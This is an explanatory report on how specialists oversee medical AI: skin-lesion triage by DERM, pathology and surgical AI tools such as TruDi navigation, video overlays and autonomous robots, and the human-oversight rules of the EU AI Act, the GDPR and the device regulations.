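NHS hospitals use DERM, AI software from the British company Skin Analytics, to discharge some patients with suspected skin cancer. Only about 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals turn out to be cancer, and there are too few dermatologists to see everyone quickly. After a GP refers a patient, trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then classifies the lesion, choosing the most serious type if it has features of more than one. If DERM classifies it as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice about changes to look out for. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the images.

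NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows this for three years while the company and hospitals gather more evidence. DERM can assess only adults, and about a quarter of lesions are ineligible, including those under hair or nails and on the palms and soles. A healthcare professional must also review the result for anyone with black or brown skin, because nearly all the evidence comes from white patients. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must consent. It suggests that hospitals start with a human review of DERM's results and drop it "once there is local confidence", but doesn't specify what miss rate a hospital should reach first.

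In one of several studies NICE weighed, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists looking at images. In another, it was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. Neither difference in sensitivity was clear, and neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent. DERM was much worse at recognising lesions that were not cancer, with a specificity of 45.0%, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists who saw patients in person.

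NICE also cites an estimate that human review would raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 1,000 eligible patients, 60 of them with cancer, DERM alone would miss three cancers, and review would reduce this to about one. If DERM's specificity were 42%, as the company's economic model assumes, it would discharge about 400 of the 1,000 patients. In one study, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, they would call back 160 to 200 people to find two more cancers. At the company's price of £17 each, 400 reviews would cost only about £3,400 per extra cancer found, but dermatologists would then have to see the people called back, though some of them would have other skin conditions that need treatment.

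*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in north-west England. The trust had dermatologists review every proposed discharge. Of the 311 lesions they reviewed for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, they sent 80 for an in-person appointment and found four cancers that DERM had called benign. That is one cancer for every 78 reviews, whereas a radiologist reading the chest X-rays that software cleared would find something significant in about one in 400. Three of the four cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and the fourth was a more dangerous squamous cell carcinoma. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature.

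Earnshaw and colleagues are also concerned that a wrong label from DERM could influence the dermatologist who reviews a lesion, and they suggest showing only whether the lesion is likely to be malignant, premalignant or benign. Among 318 biopsied lesions, DERM's label matched the exact diagnosis 28.6% of the time and the dermatologist's matched 61.6% of the time. DERM's lower rate is partly deliberate, because it is designed to err towards serious labels.

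The largest account of autonomous use is more favourable. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports a conference presentation by Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London on 8,391 patients at two hospital sites. The AI discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other without a clinician's review. Missed cancers were rare, and the researchers found no harm within the available follow-up. However, if a patient is discharged without a biopsy, a missed cancer is found only if they come back, so these findings depend heavily on how long the follow-up lasted. The estimated saving of 2,851 clinician hours is relative to in-person appointments, and having dermatologists assess photographs without AI would also have saved some of those hours.

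Hospitals are adopting DERM before NICE's three years end. Skin Analytics (2026) states that 25 NHS trusts use it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports its introduction at all 18 trusts in the South East. Skin Analytics claims that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer. Four cancers in 311 reviews would make it 98.7%, though with so few cancers the true figure at that trust could be 99.5%. Discharging every patient would be right about 94% of the time, so even a small difference in this figure matters.

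The British Association of Dermatologists said in 2025 that every patient should have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence (The Independent, *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*). This is reasonable given the figures from north-west England, where a quick look at the photographs found cancers fairly often. It also takes much less of a dermatologist's time than an appointment.

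### Cervical smears and tissue slides

Pathologists have kept closer control of their slides. In cervical screening, a specialist looks for abnormal cells in a smear that may contain tens of thousands of normal ones. Hologic's Genius system scans the slide, and its AI picks out the cells most likely to matter and displays them in a gallery. The FDA authorised the system in January 2024.

Hologic's instructions (2024) require the user to review every object in the gallery, because the software does not rank them by importance. Someone who stopped after the first few could miss an abnormal one. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the user must examine the glass slide under a microscope. The FDA (2024) adds that qualified cytologists and pathologists should interpret the images together with the patient's screening history and other risk factors.

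None of this helps if the software leaves the only abnormal cells out of the gallery, because a reader who sees nothing suspicious has little reason to check the glass slide.

With Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021 for prostate biopsies, the pathologist must review the whole scanned slide before the software marks the place most likely to contain cancer.

Caution is warranted with tissue slides because a pathologist's report on a biopsy often leads directly to surgery or chemotherapy, with no more definitive test to correct a mistake. By contrast, when screening software wrongly flags a mammogram or a mole, a biopsy usually corrects the mistake before treatment begins.

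### What leaves without a specialist's check

| Test | Released without a specialist's check | Limits | Who sees the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | Results that pass every rule | Acceptable quality control, no critical value, no large change from the last result | Laboratory specialist |
| ECG printouts | None, if doctors follow the cardiology bodies' advice | A physician confirms the interpretation | The treating doctor or an over-reader |
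| Diabetic eye photographs (IDx-DR) | Negative results | Gradable photographs and a repeat test in a year | Eye specialist, for positive and ungradable results |
| Skin lesions (DERM) | Benign results | Consenting adults with eligible lesions; human review for black or brown skin | Dermatologist |
| Cervical smears (Genius) | None | The reader views the whole gallery | Cytologist or pathologist, using the glass slide if in doubt |
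| Prostate biopsies (Paige Prostate) | None | The pathologist reviews the slide before seeing the AI's mark | Pathologist |

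## Surgical AI and who must be in the operating room

A surgeon who doubts an AI output during an operation may have only a few seconds to decide what to do, and she cannot take back a cut, whereas a pathologist who doubts an AI mark on a tissue slide can look at the slide again the next morning. How long the surgeon has depends on whether the software plans the operation beforehand, shows where an instrument is, marks safe and dangerous tissue on live video, or controls a robot that carries out part of the procedure.

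The times in the table are rough estimates based on how surgeons use each kind of product. A Doppler probe detects blood flow, so it can locate an artery the surgeon cannot see.

| Type of surgical AI | AI output | Time to check it | What the surgeon can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A 3D model of the anatomy or a proposed plan | Minutes to days | The original scans and the patient's history |
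| Navigation | An instrument's position on a scan | Seconds, during a pause | A landmark she can see, the camera view, Doppler |
| Overlay | Outlines on live video | Seconds, or longer if she stops operating | The plain video, navigation, Doppler |
| Robotic step | Movement through tissue | Minutes for the plan, then a second or so to stop a wrong movement | The approved plan and her view of the tool |

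### Plans made before the operation

Planning software can turn a CT or MRI scan into a three-dimensional model of a patient's organs. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Preoperative Planning in Surgery* reports that AI cut the time to outline structures on a scan from 30–60 minutes to a few seconds, with Dice scores above 0.95. A Dice score is twice the area or volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect match scores 1.

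A model's output can get a high score despite a dangerous omission. If a patient's blood vessels have a volume of 50 ml and the model leaves out a 2 ml branch, the Dice score is still 0.98. The surgeon may then cut the branch because she does not expect it. She could find the mistake by checking the original scan for ten minutes, which would still preserve most of the time the model saves.

Extra time to review an AI's output helps a surgeon less when she has nothing independent to compare it with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases. The surgeons then saw expert reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so their first judgement had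 more often been too generous than too harsh. Leon and colleagues concluded that the main problem was accepting plausible but wrong reasoning.

### Navigation and the TruDi injury reports

A navigation system tracks the surgeon's instrument and shows its position on a scan taken earlier. Staff must first match the scan to the patient on the operating table, a step called registration. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Tools Across the Hepato-Pancreato-Biliary Surgical Pathway* explains that they often use surface landmarks or markers for this. If the match is a few millimetres off, the displayed positions will be off too. Tissue can also shift during the operation, which makes the scan out of date.

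The surgeon can test the match by touching a structure she can see and comparing its real position with its position on the display. She has to do this before she cuts. A good match near the surface does not guarantee a good match deeper in.

When the match is good, this kind of guidance may improve an operation. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* describes RIDERS, a randomised trial in which 133 patients had surgery. Three-dimensional AI guidance reduced how often surgeons left cancer at the edge of the tissue they removed, next to a bundle of nerves and vessels they were trying to preserve. But only 82 patients reached 12 months of follow-up, too few to tell whether the guidance affected recurrence or recovery.

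The best-known safety concerns involve TruDi, a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery. Its distributor Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that TruDi now included AI. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. The reported injuries include a leak of the fluid around the brain, a puncture in the base of the skull and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

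Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The company said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the alleged injuries.

The reports are not enough to settle this. They rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in four years), but Reuters does not give the number of operations. If, hypothetically, surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations a year at first and 10,000 a year later, there would have been reports for 0.27% of operations before the change and 0.25% after it. The earlier period also included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals postponed many operations. Several people can report the same incident, and the FDA warns that reports often lack detail and cannot be used alone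 to assign blame.

Even a real increase in the error rate would not show that AI caused it. According to Acclarent, TruDi uses machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged injuries involved the instrument's location, which also depends on tracking and registration. A software update might have disturbed these functions, or the AI might have mislabelled the anatomy around a correctly located instrument, but the reports do not establish either. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 across all devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

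None of this rules out TruDi as the cause. Surgeons may also fail to report errors, so the true number may be higher. To find the cause, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version, a record of what the display showed, and evidence of where the instrument actually was and whether the surgeon was using the AI features.

Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. The same surgeon performed both operations. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not review those records. If the account is right, having a qualified specialist holding the instrument did not protect the patient, because he had not learned from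 any other source that the displayed position was wrong.

### Marks on live video

Overlays mark anatomy on the video the surgeon watches. In pituitary surgery, the surgeon passes a camera and instruments through the nose to reach the pituitary gland beneath the brain. The gland sits in the sella, a bony hollow with a carotid artery on either side. The surgeon has to open the sella without damaging either artery.

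*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports an early trial of an overlay for this operation at a London hospital. The software outlined the sella and, in later cases, the carotid arteries on a second monitor, leaving the main picture unchanged. The outlines stayed off until the surgical team pressed a foot pedal, and they lagged 50 to 100 milliseconds behind the camera. If the tissue were moving across the picture at 20 mm a second, the outlines would be 1 to 2 mm out of place, but the surgeon could avoid this by holding the camera still. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a similar delay of 0.09 seconds for a Japanese system used in ten gallbladder operations.

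Delay was a smaller problem than accuracy. In the first operation, the London software marked part of the area over a carotid artery as sella, which would have made it look safe to enter. The patient was not harmed. The team used the overlay just before opening the bone and the membrane beneath it, when they routinely consult image guidance and Doppler, so they could compare the outline with both while nobody was cutting. They also used it for training and education rather than as their main guide.

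The software often failed to mark the carotid arteries at all. On test images before the trial, it found only 13.6% of the carotid area, and only 54.3% of the area it labelled as carotid was correct. Khan and colleagues later trained it on more images, and its marks became more accurate, though still inconsistent. A surgeon using such a system cannot assume that unmarked tissue is safe. The display's confidence score cannot warn the surgeon about an artery the software has missed completely, because the software calculates the score from the area it has marked.

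Six operations with the overlay are far too few to measure its effect on rare injuries. In two other cases, the computer failed to start, and the team operated without the overlay. They could do so because it was added to a procedure they already knew how to perform.

Surgeons have less opportunity to stop and compare when they are cutting through tissue. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch videos of bowel operations with or without AI highlighting. Three of the five videos showed real injuries: two to the ureter, which carries urine from the kidney, and one to the pancreas. The operating surgeon had missed the first ureter injury, which doctors discovered two days later. The harmful movements lasted only 10 to 18 seconds in each injury video. Viewers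 could watch each video only once and had to stop it when they thought an injury had occurred.

| Injury | Harmful sequence | Recognised at all, plain video | Recognised at all, AI video | Recognised during the sequence, plain video | Recognised during the sequence, AI video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 10 seconds | 22.7% | 40.0% | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 18 seconds | 28.0% | 50.7% | 4.0% | 18.7% |
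| Pancreas | 10 seconds | 70.7% | 77.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The highlighting clearly helped surgeons recognise ureter injuries, and it did not significantly increase false alarms on the two videos without an injury. But even with the AI, and after being told that some videos contained an adverse event, about four in five surgeons still failed to recognise the ureter injuries as they happened. The task was to recognise an injury after it had occurred, so the results do not show how many injuries an overlay would prevent. Anaut, which makes the software, was one of the institutions behind the study.

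A correct overlay may also draw attention away from things it does not mark. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that drivers with a display projected into their view were less likely to see pedestrians, and that pilots with a similar display followed their flight path better but missed critical, unexpected events more often. Four of the 14 papers in the review examined whether this happens in surgery. Even when the overlay is correct, a surgeon may need to look occasionally at the image without it.

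### Whether surgeons follow a wrong overlay

No published experiment appears to measure how often surgeons follow deliberately wrong overlays while operating, either on patients or in a simulator. This gap is serious because equivalent experiments in mammography showed that even very experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions.

The closest evidence comes from AI overlays that contained the software's own errors. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024), 24 participants drew the sella on six still images, then saw the AI's outline and could change their own. Average Dice scores rose from 66.2% to 78.9% for medical students and from 73.4% to 74.5% for experts. Accuracy reportedly got worse on 22.2% of the students' images and 16.7% of the experts'.

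Those last figures are doubtful. The experts changed only 14 of their 36 outlines, but the study reports that their accuracy changed on 19. The students' figures have the same problem, with 25 changed outlines and 32 changes in accuracy. The direction of the results is more useful. Experts used the AI less than students did and gained less from it. Junior trainees scored higher (80.1%) than experts using the same AI, but probably not because they understood the anatomy better. The team had trained the AI on outlines from the same annotation process that supplied the correct answers, so anyone who copied the AI may have had an advantage.

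*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) planted errors in text advice for urgent medical decisions. Its simulated AI was right 75% of the time, and its participants included 20 people from surgery, mostly residents. Participants read the advice on a display as the case unfolded. This is a useful model for part of a surgical experiment, but reading a wrong recommendation is different from seeing a line drawn on the tissue in front of you.

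Researchers could test this directly by having surgeons operate on realistic models, with the sella outline moved over a carotid artery in some of them, and recording who opened the bone in the wrong place. Recording who used Doppler first would also show whether a second source protected them. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* compares basic and enhanced versions of an AI display among 70 clinicians. A similar comparison could show whether a confidence score helps surgeons reject a misplaced outline.

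Testing trainees would matter most, because they have the most to gain from an AI overlay and are probably the least able to notice when it is wrong. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainee surgeons five or six years out of medical school identified the surface of the gallbladder with only 62% accuracy without AI, and did so more precisely with it. But if the software marks the wrong surface, a trainee who struggles to find the right one has little basis for rejecting it.

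### Levels of robot autonomy

Most surgical robots do not make decisions or act independently. A surgeon using the da Vinci system, for example, controls every movement of the instruments from a console. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the 49 robots found in FDA records from 2015 to 2023 on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
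|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | da Vinci |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a programmed action for a specific task | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the treatment map is complete |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 (6%) | TSolution One, which cuts bone for joint replacements |
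| 4. High autonomy | Operates with minimal human intervention | 0 | None |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 | None |

The other two Level 3 robots take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Autonomy does not necessarily involve AI. Neither the FDA summary nor the marketing material for TSolution One mentions machine learning, whereas Senhance, at Level 2, uses it to help control the camera. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3, had accompanying clinical test data.

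The levels are not precise enough for a rule about who must be present. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone cutting at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues place robotic bone cutting at Level 3. A law that required a surgeon in the room only up to Level 3 would therefore cover the bone-cutting robot under Lee and colleagues' classification but not under the one in *Surgery 4.0*.

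*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a more useful breakdown from an international technical report, based on who generates the options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result. With da Vinci, the surgeon does all four. With TSolution One, software generates a plan, the surgeon approves it, the robot cuts the bone, and the surgeon watches the tool and a monitor. A rule could require a surgeon to be present whenever a person has to monitor the machine, whatever its level of autonomy.

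Watching a robot is a different task from operating. The surgeon has usually checked the plan already, so during the cut she needs to notice if the tool is leaving the planned area, the patient has moved or the plan was wrong. If the robot rarely makes mistakes, she will have nothing to correct in most operations, and her attention may drift.

### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiment

Researchers led by Johns Hopkins University published an experiment in *Science Robotics* in July 2025 in which their robot clipped and cut the duct and artery that surgeons have to divide before removing a gallbladder. The robot completed 17 tasks on each of eight pig gallbladders outside the body, without human intervention.

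The robot used two AI models trained on human demonstrations. One used the camera images to choose the next instruction in ordinary language, such as placing a clip or correcting the position of an arm. The other turned that instruction into movements. The robot could therefore respond to differences between gallbladders and recover from its own mistakes, whereas an ordinary bone-cutting robot follows a fixed plan.

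All eight attempts succeeded, although the robot was slower than a surgeon. Eight is a small sample, and a robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. The organs also had no blood flow and did not move with breathing, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could handle sudden bleeding or movement. The results show that AI can carry out a delicate sequence of steps, but they do not justify leaving a patient alone with the robot.

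### What a person in the room can do

Three people might supervise an AI output during an operation. The responsible surgeon performs or directs the operation and is accountable for it. The referring specialist sent the patient for the procedure and knows the case. For a pituitary tumour, this might be an endocrinologist, a doctor who treats hormone disorders. A remote supervisor watches from elsewhere and may be able to speak to the team or control the robot.

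Any of them can prevent an injury only if they act quickly enough:

time to notice + time to take over < time until irreversible harm

In the videos of ureter injuries, the harmful movements lasted 10 and 18 seconds. A surgeon who noticed after five seconds and took two more to stop the instrument would have intervened during either sequence, but one who needed a minute to arrive from the next room would have been too late for both, regardless of skill.

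A patient whose surgery is supervised remotely also needs a capable surgeon nearby, although a remote supervisor can sometimes react faster than someone next door. In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with an average delay of about 155 milliseconds, which is short enough to stop a robot arm. But a remote surgeon cannot press on a bleeding vessel or open the abdomen if the robot or the connection fails.

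The same problem can arise inside the operating room. A surgeon at a da Vinci console is a few metres from the patient and not scrubbed in, so someone else has to control any bleeding until she is ready. Whoever takes over also needs to know how to finish the operation without the AI. Surgeons who nearly always use it may get too little practice operating without it, which would make them less effective as a safeguard.

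### Existing rules on presence

The most detailed US rule concerns trainees. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays a teaching surgeon for an operation involving a resident only if she is present for its critical or key parts and immediately available throughout. She does not usually need to be present when the wound is opened or closed. If she is responsible for two overlapping operations, their critical parts must not happen at the same time, and she must arrange for another qualified surgeon to be available when she is not.

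This requirement is a condition of payment and does not address AI, but it is a reasonable model because a supervising surgeon and a resident divide the work much as a surgeon and a robot might. The critical parts would include any step in which the machine could cause serious harm before someone outside the room could arrive. However, a resident can stop and ask for help, while software may not detect that it needs help. Surgeons would also have to decide before the operation which parts are critical, since an AI error could turn a routine step into an emergency.

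Japan's health ministry added remote surgery to its telemedicine guidance in 2019, for cases in which another doctor is with the patient. That doctor does not have to be the one already treating the patient.

Robot makers and regulators also build in a role for the surgeon. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 because cleared systems require the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description does not fit a robot that cuts bone while the surgeon watches. With Level 2 and Level 3 robots, the surgeon acts as the safeguard by reviewing the options and deciding which automated action the robot should carry out. Separately, FDA policy on decision-support software treats time pressure as a reason for closer regulation.

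These conditions do not always require the surgeon to be beside the patient. CorPath GRX, a Level 2 robot for procedures inside blood vessels, lets the doctor steer with a joystick from a separate workspace. A hospital therefore has to decide who will stay with the patient and what that person must be able to do.

China's 2017 rules on "AI-assisted treatment" apply to surgery with robotic systems and set training and experience requirements for the operating surgeon. These help ensure that the person supervising the robot can take over, but they are separate from any requirement that an additional specialist attend.

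*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, also states that the surgeon is responsible for any decision made while delivering care. It suggests that she tell the patient beforehand what the AI will do, how she will check and override it, and how much experience she has with it. The patient could reasonably ask then who will be in the room and whether that person could finish the operation without the AI.

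### Whether the referring specialist should attend

None of these rules requires the referring specialist to be in the operating room, but there is an argument for having her there. She may know things that the software and the surgeon do not, such as why the patient chose a less extensive operation or how an earlier treatment changed the anatomy. She might notice if the AI proposes a plan that conflicts with what she knows. She could also help if the surgeon finds something unexpected and has to choose between removing more tissue and stopping.

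But most of this knowledge is useful before the operation. The referring specialist can review the plan, point out anything that does not fit the patient and record which decisions she wants to discuss. If a question arises during the operation, the surgeon can pause and phone her. This would not work during a bleed, but an endocrinologist in the room could not stop the bleeding either. She also would not normally be qualified to judge whether an outline on the video follows the edge of the sella, so although she specializes in the patient's disease, she is not a specialist in this output under the definition used for other AI outputs.

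Attending these operations would also take an endocrinologist a lot of time. The London hospital in the pituitary studies performs about 150 to 200 of them a year. If each took three hours, she would spend 450 to 600 hours a year in the operating room, or roughly a quarter to a third of a full-time job. The overlay was in use for only a short part of each operation. She would probably do more good by spending those hours in clinics or in planning meetings before surgery.

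Requiring the referring specialist to be present could also make it unclear who is responsible. If she and the surgeon both see a doubtful AI mark, each may assume the other has checked it. A second surgeon with a defined task, such as confirming the position with Doppler before anyone opens the bone, would be a better safeguard.

Sometimes a second specialist needs to attend because the operation requires their skill. Medicare's 2019 coverage decision on replacing a heart valve through a catheter required a cardiologist and a heart surgeon to take part jointly in the procedure. The rule depended on what they could do during the procedure, not on whether either had referred the patient. A hospital could apply the same test to surgical AI by asking which errors are possible at each step, who could recognise them and who could take over in time. A specialist who reviews an AI plan the day before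 may be enough, but an overlay or a robot acting on tissue requires a surgeon who is already in the room.

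## European law on human oversight of medical AI

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, will require human oversight of most medical AI but not specialist approval of each output. These duties start in August 2028 for medical devices, though a separate reform could remove them before then. Meanwhile, hospitals follow older rules on devices, personal data and radiation, as well as national laws, some of which come closer to requiring a human decision about every patient.

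### What manufacturers must build in

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. A medical AI product is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".

The provider's duties are in Article 14. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

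- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse the output"
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out, or do both. In the overlay that the London team tested in pituitary surgery, the foot pedal that turns on the outlines is a built-in safeguard. An instruction to confirm the position of the carotid arteries with Doppler before opening the bone would be a safeguard for the hospital to carry out.

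How much a stop button helps depends on the product. A surgeon can stop a bone-cutting robot before it leaves the planned area, but stopping software that clears mammograms does not help women who have already received a normal result. A robot that has just cut an artery is not in a safe state just because it has stopped, since someone still has to control the bleeding. This is a reason to read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring a capable person near such a robot, although the article contains no rule about who must be in the operating room.

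### What hospitals must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital to use the system according to its instructions, monitor how it performs, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the hospital has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

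A hospital that gave a radiologist so many AI results to check that she had no time to look at the images would arguably have failed to provide the "support" that Article 26 requires. But the article sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to argue this from the circumstances.

Hospitals must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for breast screening, because interval cancers can appear two years after a mammogram. By then, a hospital that had kept its logs for only the minimum period might be unable to tell what the software had shown the radiologist.

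Article 26 of the AI Act does not generally require hospitals to tell patients about the AI, because its duty to inform people covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead.

### Whether a specialist has to approve each output

Neither article mentions specialists. The competence an overseer needs depends on the task. If the instructions require her to compare each AI mark with the CT scan, she must be able to read the scan, which usually means that she is a radiologist. If they require the hospital to audit a monthly sample of cleared films, the auditor also needs to know some statistics. A manufacturer could design a chest X-ray product for GPs to oversee, although the American College of Radiology would not consider most GPs qualified to check its output.

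Neither article requires anyone to approve every output. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to reject an output "in any particular situation", but not a duty to examine each one.

Article 14(5) imposes such a duty only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two suitably qualified people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where the law considers it disproportionate. Legislators could have required a similar check on every output of medical AI, but did not. A two-person rule for mammograms would have prohibited MASAI's use of one radiologist for most women.

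A duty to review each output can still arise indirectly. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, so a regulator might decide that every case must be reviewed when AI diagnoses cancer from a biopsy. The manufacturer's instructions can have the same effect, because Article 26 requires the hospital to follow them. For example, Hologic's US instructions for its cervical screening system require the reader to view every object in the gallery. If its European instructions were the same, a hospital whose readers viewed only the first few objects would breach Article 26 once it applied. But if a system is approved for autonomous use and the manufacturer's instructions do not call for a reader, Article 26 does not require one.

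### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments in force since 27 July 2026. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the change partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

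| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus comes into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit because product rules already cover them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

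A system already on the market or in use before August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore keep using 2027 software without any duty under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless, though countries may differ on whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. How long other systems stay exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. The software update that shifted one breast screening product's recall rate would have mattered to patients, but it might not have changed the product's design.

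The Omnibus moved only machinery out of the part of Annex I to which the high-risk duties apply directly, so those duties still apply to medical devices. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, reports that Parliament wanted to incorporate the AI requirements into the rules for each type of product, but that the Council, which represents national governments, prevailed. As a compromise, the Commission can limit some duties where product rules give equivalent or better protection. These include the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, so the Commission cannot use this power to relieve hospitals of their duty to assign competent people.

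### What applies until August 2028

Since May 2021, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has governed the sale of medical software in the EU, and a parallel regulation covers laboratory tests. The MDR classifies software by how much harm a wrong decision based on it could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in at least class IIa, and in the highest class, III, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in all these classes. The manufacturer must state who should use the product and for what purpose, provide clinical evidence for that purpose, and monitor safety after sale.

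None of this requires a human reading. ChestLink's CE mark covers autonomous reporting, but Transpara's European certificate does not. A hospital that used Transpara on mammograms that no human read would be going beyond the purpose that its manufacturer had to support with evidence.

The AI Act also requires hospitals and manufacturers to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure that this knowledge is sufficient.

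The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, comes closer to a rule about individual decisions. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Telling a woman that her mammogram is normal plausibly has such an effect, because a wrong result could delay her treatment. Such a decision can rely on health data only if the patient explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. A country could therefore legislate for autonomous screening, or a hospital could ask each patient for consent, as NHS hospitals must before they use DERM on skin lesions.

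A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a doctor signs it. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, if a clinic follows an AI score in practically every case, the score might count as the decision even though a doctor signs the result. It is unclear how far courts would extend this ruling to medicine.

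### The proposed revision of the device rules

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of the device rules. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year in total. The proposal would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where machinery is now listed. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, so Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to medical AI.

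The Commission could then add similar requirements to the device rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the Commission would have to do this, whereas Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes it as a possibility and notes that there was no draft. If the move took effect before the Commission acted, neither set of oversight duties would apply in the meantime.

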